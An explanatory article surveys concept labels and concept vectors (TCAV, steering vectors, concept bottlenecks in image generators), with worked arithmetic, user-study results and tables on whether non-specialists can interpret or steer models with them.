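# Concept labels as explanations of generative models, and whether non-specialists can use them

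## What a concept label is and how it is tied to a model

A concept label is a word or short phrase, such as "empathetic" or "smiling", that names a pattern in the internal activity of an artificial neural network. Researchers attach these labels to generative models, the systems that write text or make pictures. A screen can show the label beside a number that indicates how the model is disposed to answer, or put the label on a slider that changes what the model produces. The label stands in for thousands of numbers that people without training in machine learning can't interpret. How well it does so depends on how someone tied the word to the model and whether users understand the word the same way.

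### From a word to a display

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on, until the final layer produces the output. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open language model in which each layer computes 5,120 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Such a list can be treated as a point. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 5,120 numbers fix a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions, where distances and directions are calculated in the same way.

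Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represent words as directions in an image classifier's activation space. To define "striped", they collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, run both through the network, record the activations at one layer, and find the direction that leads from the random set towards the striped one. They call this direction a concept activation vector. Later authors use the terms persona vector, style vector or steering vector, and "concept vector" covers them all. The vector is calculated only from the examples, without using the word "striped", and Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce one.

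*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) applies the method in an interface for people who design their own chatbots. For "empathy" and seven other traits, a language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote pairs of opposed instructions and situations to respond to, such as a friend losing a job. For empathy, one instruction asked for "compassion and genuine care" and the other for detachment. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responded under both kinds of instruction, and a third model checked that the replies showed the trait. The researchers then computed one vector per trait from the small model's activations for those replies. When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the program measures how far the resulting activations lie along each vector and shows the measurements in a chart.

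### Who supplies the word

Kim and colleagues describe their concepts as "user-defined", and they wanted a method that requires little or no machine-learning expertise. But they call the person who gathers the examples an "analyst", and they took the concepts for their tests from existing image collections or an image search engine.

In later chatbot interfaces, the research team usually chooses the words. Chen and colleagues picked age, gender, education and socioeconomic status because these attributes bear on decisions such as hiring and loans. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) let users move a slider between "budget" and "luxury" but not choose the labels. The team had selected this dimension and four others based on what they could extract from the data attached to Yelp reviews. For *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*,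 Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) took Reddit comments already labelled with 27 emotion categories and mapped these onto the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used software to name the concepts. It extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts for a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units stand for named concepts.

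Users rarely define concepts themselves, partly because doing so takes work. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that every concept needs its own examples, which someone must typically label by hand. Language models can now write examples with little human effort, but they then partly define the concept. When Claude Haiku writes the instructions for empathy, the vector reflects that model's version of empathy. Bo and colleagues mention, only as possibilities, that users could write their own examples or that a program could build a vector from one person's ratings of past replies.

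### The arithmetic, with two numbers instead of thousands

The simpler way to compute a concept vector is the difference of means. One averages the activations of the examples with the concept, averages those of the examples without it, and subtracts. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the examples with the concept average (4, 1), and the examples without it average (1, −3). Then

v = (4, 1) − (1, −3) = (3, 4),

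and the length of v is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

Suppose a new input produces the activation a = (2, 1). To score it, we multiply the matching entries of a and v and add the products, which gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Dividing by the length of v gives 10/5 = 2, which is how far a extends in the direction of v. Karny and colleagues divide by the length again because they found that scores for different traits had very different scales. Here that gives 10/25 = 0.4, the same distance as a fraction of v's length.

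A score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. The average example with the concept scores 3.2 and the average example without it scores −1.8, so the new input is closer to the examples with the concept. The midpoint between the two averages is 0.7, so zero is not the neutral point. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by measuring from the overall average of the examples. Karny and colleagues instead had Claude Haiku write prompts that expressed each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible, and then rescaled the scores so that the extremes became 1 and −1. A reading of 40% for "empathetic" on their chart therefore means 40% of the highest score reached by prompts that another model wrote. The percentages on Chen and colleagues' dashboard measure the system's confidence that the user belongs to a category such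 as "male", but a user can't tell which kind of percentage they are seeing from the percent sign alone.

Steering uses the same vector to change the output. While the model generates, a program adds a multiple of v to the activations:

new activation = a + λv,

where λ is the steering strength. At λ = 0.5 the activation (2, 1) moves to (2, 1) + (1.5, 2) = (3.5, 3), and the later layers carry on from there. The score rises from 2 to 4.5, well past the average of the examples that defined the concept, so even a modest-looking setting can push a model beyond anything in them. Diallo and colleagues compare λ to a fader, the sliding control on a sound desk. A negative value pushes away from the concept.

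### The classifier, and why it can point elsewhere

Kim and colleagues instead computed their vectors with a linear classifier, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the input by whether the total is above or below a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the formula separates the two groups of examples as well as it can. Geometrically, the classifier places a flat boundary between the groups, and the concept vector is the arrow at right angles to that boundary.

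The two methods can give different arrows from the same examples. Suppose that in the toy layer the second number also varies widely for reasons unrelated to the concept, with a variance of 16 against 1 for the first, and that the two vary independently. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, divides each difference in averages by the variance, so its arrow points along (3/1, 4/16) = (3, 0.25). It gives the second number little weight because that number's high variance makes it a poor guide for sorting. But the two averages differ most in the second number, and steering along (3, 0.25) would barely change it.

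In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in image networks. They added artificial concepts to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they could compare each picture with and without the concept and find the true direction. The classifier's vectors separated the examples better, but the vectors from their proposed method were closer to the true direction at every layer they tested. When a concept is simply present or absent, that method amounts to taking the difference of means. A linear classifier can also have the advantage. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* describes examples that overlap considerably along the difference-of-means line, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. A slider built on such a difference-of-means vector might still work, but a score read from it would often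 be wrong.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the two vectors are different kinds of mathematical object. A classifier's weights assign a score to a position, while a difference of means is a displacement from one position to another. Computers store both as lists of the same length, so it is easy to use one in place of the other, but doing so requires extra assumptions that authors often leave unstated. Bo and colleagues, for example, use classifier weights as a displacement when they steer a model.

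A concept vector also depends on what the concept is contrasted with. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes vectors that contrast a quality with its opposite from vectors that contrast it with its absence. Subtracting cruel replies from kind ones gives a different vector from subtracting neutral replies, though a slider could be labelled "kind" in both cases. If the contrast is a random sample, the vector also varies with the examples drawn. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of a difference-of-means vector shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of random examples, but more examples of the same kind cannot correct for a biased selection. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which different example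 sets led to conflicting explanations of the same model output.

### Whether a concept is a direction at all

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a straight direction in activation space. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis and dispute how far it holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent every feature this way, from a weak one, in which they represent some of them this way. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so Tuesday has no direction of its own, and some arrange numbers in a spiral when they add. But researchers have found usable directions for concepts including sentiment, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and truthfulness.

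The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that any such claim name one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. By that standard, finding a good vector for "empathetic" in one chatbot does not justify assuming that the same chatbot has a good vector for "sarcastic", or that its successor has one for "empathetic".

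Their survey also includes a case where the direction existed but the label was wrong. Researchers trained a model on records of Othello games and then looked for the state of the board in its activations. Linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white ones. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move.

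### Four things that "it works" can mean

Someone who reports that a concept label works may mean any of four things, and showing that one is true does not show that the others are.

Label fit, or how well a vector matches its label, is the easiest property to measure. Researchers can check whether the vector sorts new examples correctly, or whether its scores rise as the quality gets stronger. Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write prompts at five levels of each trait. The share of variation in scores that these levels explained ranged from 34% for hallucination (making things up) to 90% for the best-fitting trait.

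A classifier trained on a model's activations can find information that the model never uses. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies by colour alone, in a world where 90% of cats are white and 90% of dogs are black. The vector for "cat" may then lie close to the one for colour, which would make "cat" look relevant to decisions that depend only on colour. To test whether a model uses a direction, one has to change the activations and observe the output. The TCAV score of Kim and colleagues does a version of this for image classifiers, by calculating whether a tiny push along the vector would raise the score for a class. Even for the same attribute, the vector that detects it more accurately may be less effective for steering the model. Chen and colleagues trained one set of classifiers for reading and another for control. For gender, the reading set was more accurate,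 at 94% against 91%, but steering with it succeeded on only 80% of test questions, against 93% for the control set. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) states more generally that, in image models, classes that a linear classifier can separate need not have a consistent direction suited to manipulation.

A label can pass its designer's tests even when users don't recognise what it names. In an invented example, a designer wants a chart that shows when a customer-service chatbot is being "empathetic". She has a language model write 500 empathetic replies and 500 cold ones, and nearly all the empathetic ones open by restating the customer's feelings. The vector computed from these replies correctly sorts 98% of a new batch written in the same way. She then shows ordinary people the real replies that score highest and asks them for one word to describe them. They say "scripted"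 or "stalling", because those replies dwell on the complaint and fix nothing. A two-line reply that apologises and sends the refund scores low, but people call it considerate. Tests on the designer's own examples would not have revealed the problem, because the empathetic ones share the habit that the vector detects. Researchers were slow to ask people what they recognise. Diallo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that earlier work on steering had relied on automatic classifiers and illustrative examples, and that whether humans could perceive subtle changes of style remained an open question.

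A concept label is useful only if it improves what people can do, such as predict the model's behaviour, steer it, or trust it to the right degree. A person may recognise "formal" at once and still gain nothing from the chart, having just told the chatbot to be formal. Legibility concerns the first of these uses, whether someone who reads the labels forms correct expectations of what the model will do. Anwar and colleagues recall that several explanation methods became widely used because of convincing case studies and later failed basic tests of usefulness to humans. They ask that anyone who declares a method ready for practice first test it with realistic users and tasks.

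## Testing with Concept Activation Vectors: the original method and its later tests

Kim and colleagues introduced the concept vector for a procedure called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It takes a trained image classifier, a class such as "zebra" and a concept such as "striped", and returns one number for how the concept affects the classifier's prediction of that class. The method had to demand little expertise, accept any concept, including ones that nobody had considered when training the model, work without retraining the model, and describe a whole class at once. Saliency maps, a popular alternative, highlight the pixels that most influence a classification, but they explain only one picture at a time.

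### How the score works

The later layers of a classifier turn the activations at the chosen layer into one output number per class, and the class with the highest number wins. Kim and colleagues calculate how the number for "zebra" changes when the activations move a tiny step ε along the concept vector v, which they first scale to length 1:

S = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v.

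Here h(a) is the zebra output for the activation a. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast that output rises with each number in a. S, the directional derivative, is the slope of the zebra output in the direction of "striped".

The toy vector (3, 4) from the previous section becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. If the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra output. The gradient usually differs from picture to picture. If it is (1, −1) for a second zebra picture, then S = −0.2 and the same push lowers the output.

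The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 40 of 50 zebra pictures, the score for "striped" is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means it mostly counts against the class.

The score counts pictures without measuring how large the effect is in each one, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision. A concept with a tiny but consistent influence can score 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that a different measure could include size.

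### Ruling out chance

Since even a random set of pictures produces a vector, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, on the same striped pictures against a new batch of random pictures, and recompute the score each time. A meaningful concept should produce similar scores across runs. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard vectors that fail. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, the test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

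Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use a slightly different baseline. They build vectors using random pictures in place of concept pictures, average the scores of those vectors at each layer, and compare the real concept's score with that average.

According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, a practitioner may still get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another for the same model and concept. More random examples make the vector steadier, but not necessarily the score. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the problem to the yes-or-no count. When a concept has almost no influence, S is close to zero, so a trivial change in the vector can flip the sign of S. If S moves from 0.01 to −0.01 for every zebra picture, the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0.

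Their remedy replaces each vote with a smooth function of S that equals ½ at zero, approaches 1 as S rises and approaches 0 as S falls. A parameter, α, sets the function's steepness. With α = 10, the two values in the example contribute 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0. Schnoor and colleagues also show how to choose α so that each input's result is the probability that the concept really raises the output, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. Such a probability would be easier to explain to a layperson than a share of positive slopes.

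### What the first experiments showed, and to whom

Kim and colleagues found many expected associations, such as "red" with fire engines and "striped" with zebras. They also found some that a user might want to know about before trusting a model, such as the high relevance of "female" to the class "apron". Thirty pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that a network relied on arms to recognise dumbbells. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because the example pictures contained suits and ties. Such sorting lets people see what a vector responds to without any mathematics.

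For a stricter test, the researchers built a case in which they knew roughly what the right answer was. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on sets that differed in how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed how much it had relied on the image rather than the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cabs, all four networks had relied mainly on the image, while for cucumbers some had relied on the caption.

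Kim and colleagues then asked 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to work out the same thing from saliency maps. Each worker completed six tasks about one network. In each task, they saw four pictures with their saliency maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network, and how confident they felt. Workers correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

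This experiment shows that a rival method failed with lay users, but it can't show that they would have understood concept labels any better, because none of them saw a TCAV score. The researchers did discuss TCAV results with a doctor, using a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The scores showed that the model gave weight to a kind of aneurysm when it graded a case as mild, although doctors associate that sign with a more severe grade. The model did often grade mild cases too severely, and the doctor said she would like to tell it to give the sign less weight. She could use the labels because she already knew what each one should mean for a diagnosis.

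### Layers, related concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues tested three assumptions that users of concept vectors are likely to make: that the choice of layer doesn't matter, that a vector represents only the concept it is labelled with, and that it represents that concept wherever it appears in the image. They made an artificial dataset, Elements, of simple shapes with different colours and textures, so they could decide which concepts defined each class.

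To test the first assumption, they computed scores for the same concept at several layers of one network. For the class "solid red squares", the shape "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the classifiers at every layer recognised the shapes with more than 93% accuracy. Outright contradictions were rare, but for 23% of the concept-class pairs in Elements, and 14% of those they tested in a network trained on ordinary photographs, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. A display that uses only one layer would not show this disagreement. They suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept.

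The second experiment tested entanglement, in which the vector for one concept also encodes another. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and triangles, yet "red" also received a high score. The network had classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. The vector for "red" had become similar to the vector for "triangle", which raised its score. Two years later, *ICON decomposition* (2026) names instability and this absorption of correlated concepts as two problems with scores based on concept vectors.

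To test the effect of position, they collected example pictures with the concept only on the left or only on the right, and tested them on the class "striped triangles on the left". "Striped" and "triangle" scored high when the examples showed them on the left, but when the examples showed them on the right, the scores often didn't differ from those of random vectors. Researchers can use this to test whether a model is sensitive to position, but it can mislead other users. Someone whose pictures happen to show stripes only on the left gets a vector for "striped on the left" and labels it "striped".

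The checks that they recommend follow from these experiments:

- compute vectors at several layers and compare the results;
- measure how similar the vectors for related concepts are, and see whether the pattern makes sense;
- map which parts of the picture contribute to the vector.

Nicolson and colleagues tried these checks on a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, with concepts that experts had labelled. The scores looked medically sensible, since irregular features counted towards a malignant diagnosis, and would have convinced a doctor who saw only the finished chart. But when the concepts were contrasted with random images, the vectors sorted new images with only 50–65% accuracy. Contrasting each concept with images that lacked it raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", probably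 because both had been contrasted with the same images. They concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores.

### The examples and the concepts

A user who has to supply examples will probably take whatever labelled pictures are available. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much that choice matters by explaining one scene classifier with two standard collections of labelled photographs. With a simple method that matches the model's predictions to labelled concepts, the explanation for "hockey arena" consisted of "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" when they used the first collection, and "plaything" and "road" when they used the second.

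Concept vectors were just as sensitive to the choice of picture collection. For 32 concepts that occurred often enough in both collections, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors with the same label, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was below 0.1. Yet the vectors had high label fit, because each did well at separating pictures with its concept from pictures without it in its own collection. The researchers advise using examples that resemble the model's training data, but a non-specialist user of a commercial model can rarely do this.

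They also questioned the assumption that a network first recognises simple concepts and then combines them into a class. If "bathroom" depends on "toilet" and "bathtub", those concepts should be easier to learn than "bathroom". They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's activations and compared their scores with the scene classifier's, adjusting for how common each label is. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. All five main concepts in the explanation of "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The explanation might still name things often found in bathrooms, but it is doubtful that the model recognises a bathroom by recognising them first.

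### What lay people could do with concept explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk, who rated their own experience of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average. Each person saw ten pictures. Three groups received explanations built from 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which of these were present in each picture. The interface combined their marks into scores for four possible classes, and they then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. The researchers calculated these groups' accuracy from the class with the highest score. A fourth group received no concepts, only ten example pictures for each class.

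| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per picture | Accuracy at predicting the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not asked | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing among four classes would give 25%, so all the groups learned something. But the concepts gave little or no advantage over examples, which took less time. The standard deviations were between 22 and 30 percentage points, much larger than the gaps between groups. The test also favored the concepts, because the researchers used only pictures for which the explanation, with the correct concepts marked, agreed with the model.

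In a second part, people saw how often explanations of different lengths agreed with the model and chose the one they preferred. Eighty-two percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts from these choices and the falling recognition rates. The limit mostly reflects preference and effort, since accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts and they did not test prediction with more. Many methods still produce far more concepts than this. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built a tool on top of TCAV for people who aren't experts in AI, and its automatic search produced 1,211 concepts for 143 classes. They grouped these into clusters so that users would not get lost, and let users write their own notes on what each cluster showed. Users of this tool therefore see what the vectors respond to before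 choosing a word for it, whereas usually the word is chosen first.

An earlier experiment had a worse result for concepts. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, invented two block-shaped animals, Peeky and Stretchy, that differ in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal, and trained a model that used both. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. One group saw a plain grid of pictures sorted by how certain the model was. Another saw counterfactuals, which are series of pictures altered step by step to change the model's answer. The third saw rows of pictures with highlighted regions for concepts that software had discovered.

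The researchers kept 192 of the 240 people who completed the study, excluding those whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding. The concept group answered about 32% of the questions correctly, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The plain grid group answered 80.8% correctly and the counterfactual group 84.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants expected the highlights to cover all of a relevant feature and nothing else, but they often covered the whole animal. One participant pointed out that such a region could stand for colour, shape or rotation. Only 19% of the concept group realised that the background was irrelevant, compared with 96% of the plain grid group.

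These participants were lay users of machine learning, but they all held academic degrees and had passed comprehension tests after watching tutorial videos, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their confusion. The result applies less directly to concept labels, because the concepts had no names and each was only weakly correlated with the model's output. A word such as "legs" might have removed some of the ambiguity that a highlighted region leaves. The comparison with a plain display of the model's behaviour is still relevant, because an explanation should outperform such a display before anyone offers it to users.

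### When the model generates instead of classifying

TCAV depends on a classifier having one output number for "zebra", and a text generator has no equivalent number for "an empathetic reply". As *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes, a language model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. It then adds a token and repeats, perhaps hundreds of times for one reply. One could calculate how a push along the "empathetic" vector changes the probability of the token "sorry", but a reply can apologize repeatedly without being empathetic.

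Researchers therefore read concept scores or steer the model instead. Some evidence supports treating a score as a sign of what the model is doing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* summarises experiments on the language model Llama 2 in which Panickssery and colleagues found that the similarity between a behaviour's vector and the activation at a token predicted whether the behaviour was present there. But a concept score, unlike the directional derivative, doesn't measure whether the output would change.

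Steering does show whether the output changes, but it moves the activations a long way, often at every token, whereas TCAV's derivative describes an infinitesimal step. Later layers may respond quite differently to the larger change. Panickssery and colleagues found that very large steering strengths made the text less fluent. A vector also had much less effect when they used it far from the layer where they had computed it. This fits with the differences between layers that Nicolson and colleagues measured in image networks.

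Steering also produces a text or a picture rather than a number like TCAV's, so someone has to judge the result. Whether a new reply is judged more empathetic than the old one can depend on whether the judge is the researcher, a model or an ordinary user.

### Machine-made examples and blind naming

Two papers from 2026 test links between word and vector that matter for generative models. The first, *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), tests the use of generated pictures as concept examples. Karny and colleagues took the same shortcut with text when they had Claude Haiku write their trait prompts. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues had three image generators make 200 pictures for each of 41 concepts, and compared the resulting vectors with vectors from real photographs in four image classifiers.

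The average cosine similarity between the machine-made and real versions of a concept was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the generator. It varied widely by concept, and was between 0.70 and 0.82 for "guitarist" but between 0.16 and 0.31 for "cast iron". These averages are far above the similarity of less than 0.1 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between two collections of real photographs. However, the comparison makes the generators look better than they are, because Astolfi and colleagues contrasted both versions with the same set of other pictures, which by itself makes the vectors more alike.

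The generated pictures were also less varied. Vectors from two separate batches of generated pictures agreed more closely than vectors from two batches of real ones. Someone who checks only whether the vector is stable would therefore prefer the generated examples, although they cover less of what the word means. The influence scores for the classes also differed between real and generated examples, by about 0.04 on average. When the researchers edited the concept out of the class pictures, scores based on real examples fell by 0.031 on average, while those based on generated examples fell by only 0.013 to 0.016. These results come from image classifiers, and a separate test is needed to find out whether generated written examples of "empathy" also lack variety.

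The second check goes from the vector back to the word. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to take a direction in another model's activation space and write texts that produce activations in that direction. They first trained a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, on pairs of directions and matching texts. Then they rewarded it for texts whose activations in the original model had a high cosine similarity to the direction. This training uses no concept labels, and anyone who can run the original model can check how well a text matches the direction.

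To test whether the generated texts reveal a vector's label, the researchers computed difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts, each from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read eight generated texts per vector and chose among ten concept descriptions. It chose correctly in 95.8% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. For 119 behaviour vectors, which the researchers had trained by a different method, it chose correctly in 83.7%. When the judge instead read the best-matching passages from a collection of ordinary web text, its accuracy was 61.4% for the concept vectors and 51.3% for the behaviour vectors. With replies that the original model wrote while the vector was steering it, the kind of text that a person using a slider would see, its accuracy was 85.6% and 86.8%.

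Such a procedure could expose the flaw in the invented "empathetic" vector of the previous section, because the generated texts would probably keep restating the customer's feelings. The multiple-choice format is less likely to expose it, because a judge can pick "empathetic" from a list of ten if the better label, "scripted", isn't on the list. The generated texts are also rather alike, so they can show the core of what a vector responds to and miss the rest. In a related test, the researchers had a language model describe directions that software had discovered. Descriptions based on the generated texts covered only 38% of the passages that activated a direction, while descriptions based on ordinary web text covered 71%. A language model did all the judging, so whether users would recognize the concepts is untested, and they might give the same eight texts a different name.

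## Image generators built or fitted with labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each unit is trained to represent one concept from a list chosen by the designers. Later layers receive only this layer's output. A bird classifier, for example, might have units for "black wings" and "short bill" and have to name the species from such features alone. A person can read the units to see which concepts the model found in a picture, or change one and see how the answer changes. To compute a concept vector, by contrast, someone picks a word and looks for a matching direction in a model that wasn't trained to have one.

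Drawing a bird takes more information than the short list of features that may be enough to identify one. The picture also needs a pose, a branch, a background and lighting, and no list of words covers all of these.

### Named units and an unnamed channel

In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) added a channel to the concept layer for everything the labelled concepts don't cover. They built this layer into three kinds of image generator, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into a picture in one pass, and diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step.

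For each concept, the layer computes two lists of numbers from the incoming activations: w⁺ for the concept being present and w⁻ for its being absent. A small network reads both lists and estimates the probability p that the concept is present. The layer then passes on a mixture:

w = p w⁺ + (1 − p) w⁻.

Suppose that, for "smiling", w⁺ is (3, 0), w⁻ is (0, 2) and p is 0.8. The later layers then receive (2.4, 0.4). A user who wants a serious face sets p to 0, and the later layers receive (0, 2) instead.

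Training adds two penalties to the generator's usual objective. The concept loss is high when p differs from the label a person gave the training picture. The orthogonality loss is high when the unnamed list points in a similar direction to the lists for the named concepts, as measured by cosine similarity. Without this second penalty, the unnamed list could also encode the smile, and the later layers could use that information instead, so changing p would do little. Making the lists orthogonal doesn't guarantee that they hold separate information, and Ismail and colleagues list leakage between concepts among the method's limitations.

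They measured control with a score called steerability. They collected 1,000 starting points from which the generator produced a face without the concept, switched the concept on, and counted how often a separate classifier then detected it. A GAN trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, scored 25.6% on average. The score fell to 11.0% without the concept loss, 19.9% without the orthogonality loss and 16.5% without the unnamed channel. Removing the unnamed channel also made the pictures much less realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, rose to 44.1, compared with about 9 for the complete face generators.

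Much of each picture depends on numbers that have no label, and a chart of the named concepts leaves them out. A concept with p near 0 also takes up as much of the layer's output as one with p near 1, because the layer passes on w⁻ in place of w⁺. Ismail and colleagues nevertheless read the chart as a ranking, in which the most probable concepts matter most to the picture. A face with "smiling" at 2% looks serious partly because of that unit, but a chart of the top three concepts wouldn't show it.

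### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

This method requires training the generator from scratch with labelled pictures. Labelling about a fifth of the pictures makes the generator as steerable as labelling all of them, but even that is not an option for someone who wants to label an existing generator. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, leave the generator as it is and insert a small network, called a concept-bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE), at one of the generator's middle layers. Its encoder turns that layer's activations into two scores for each yes-or-no concept, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", plus 40 unnamed numbers. Its decoder turns these back into activations, from which the rest of the generator makes the picture.

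The training pictures come from the generator itself, so nobody has labelled them. Another model supplies the labels, which the researchers call pseudo-labels. They tried three sources:

- classifiers trained on labelled photographs;
- CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, given nothing but the names of the concepts;
- a version of CLIP adjusted with 128 labelled photographs.

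The CB-AE then learns by reducing five errors at once. The first compares the activations with and without the CB-AE, and the second does the same for the pictures, so that inserting it changes as little as possible. The third compares the encoder's scores with the pseudo-labels. For the last two, the program switches a randomly chosen concept and generates a new picture. The fourth error is large if the labelling model doesn't find the switched concept in that picture, and the fifth is large if the encoder doesn't find it in the changed activations. These two errors train the decoder to respond when a user changes a score. With CLIP's labels, adding them raised steerability from 6.5% to 20.6% but lowered picture quality somewhat.

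To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", the program swaps the two scores. If the encoder gives −1.2 for "smiling" and 2.0 for "not smiling", the scores correspond to a 4% probability of a smile, and swapping them raises it to 96%. The user doesn't have to choose a number, and the new scores stay within the range the decoder was trained on.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a slower method that doesn't use the decoder. It searches for a small change δ to the activations w, with no entry larger than 0.1, that makes the encoder classify w + δ as "smiling". They borrowed the search from adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to a picture so that a classifier mislabels it. In principle, the method could likewise change the encoder's label without making the face smile, so the picture itself has to be checked.

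Since this search needs only the encoder, they trained one alone, using just the pseudo-label error, and called it a concept controller. It takes less compute and often steers better. But the picture no longer passes through the named units, and the researchers don't count the result as an interpretable model. The controller's scores are computed alongside image generation, much like the concept scores computed from a vector.

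### Control, picture quality and cost

Kulkarni and colleagues measured steerability the same way as Ismail and colleagues, with 5,000 starting points per concept. They used the eight most evenly balanced concepts for faces and ten for CUB, a collection of labelled bird photographs. They took the earlier method's figures from its original paper because they could not reproduce its results with the released code. CelebA-HQ is a higher-resolution version of CelebA, and StyleGAN2 is a more advanced GAN.

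| Generator and pictures | Ismail and colleagues | CB-AE, scores swapped | CB-AE, search | Concept controller, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, CelebA | 25.6% | 47.3% | 61.1% | 51.1% |
| Diffusion model, CelebA | 13.8% | 23.7% | 38.1% | 41.5% |
| GAN, CUB | 21.3% | 20.9% | 46.0% | 48.9% |
| Diffusion model, CUB | 14.8% | 25.6% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| StyleGAN2, CelebA-HQ | no figure | 40.3% | 61.7% | 68.0% |
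| StyleGAN2, CUB | no figure | 10.5% | 65.1% | 44.7% |

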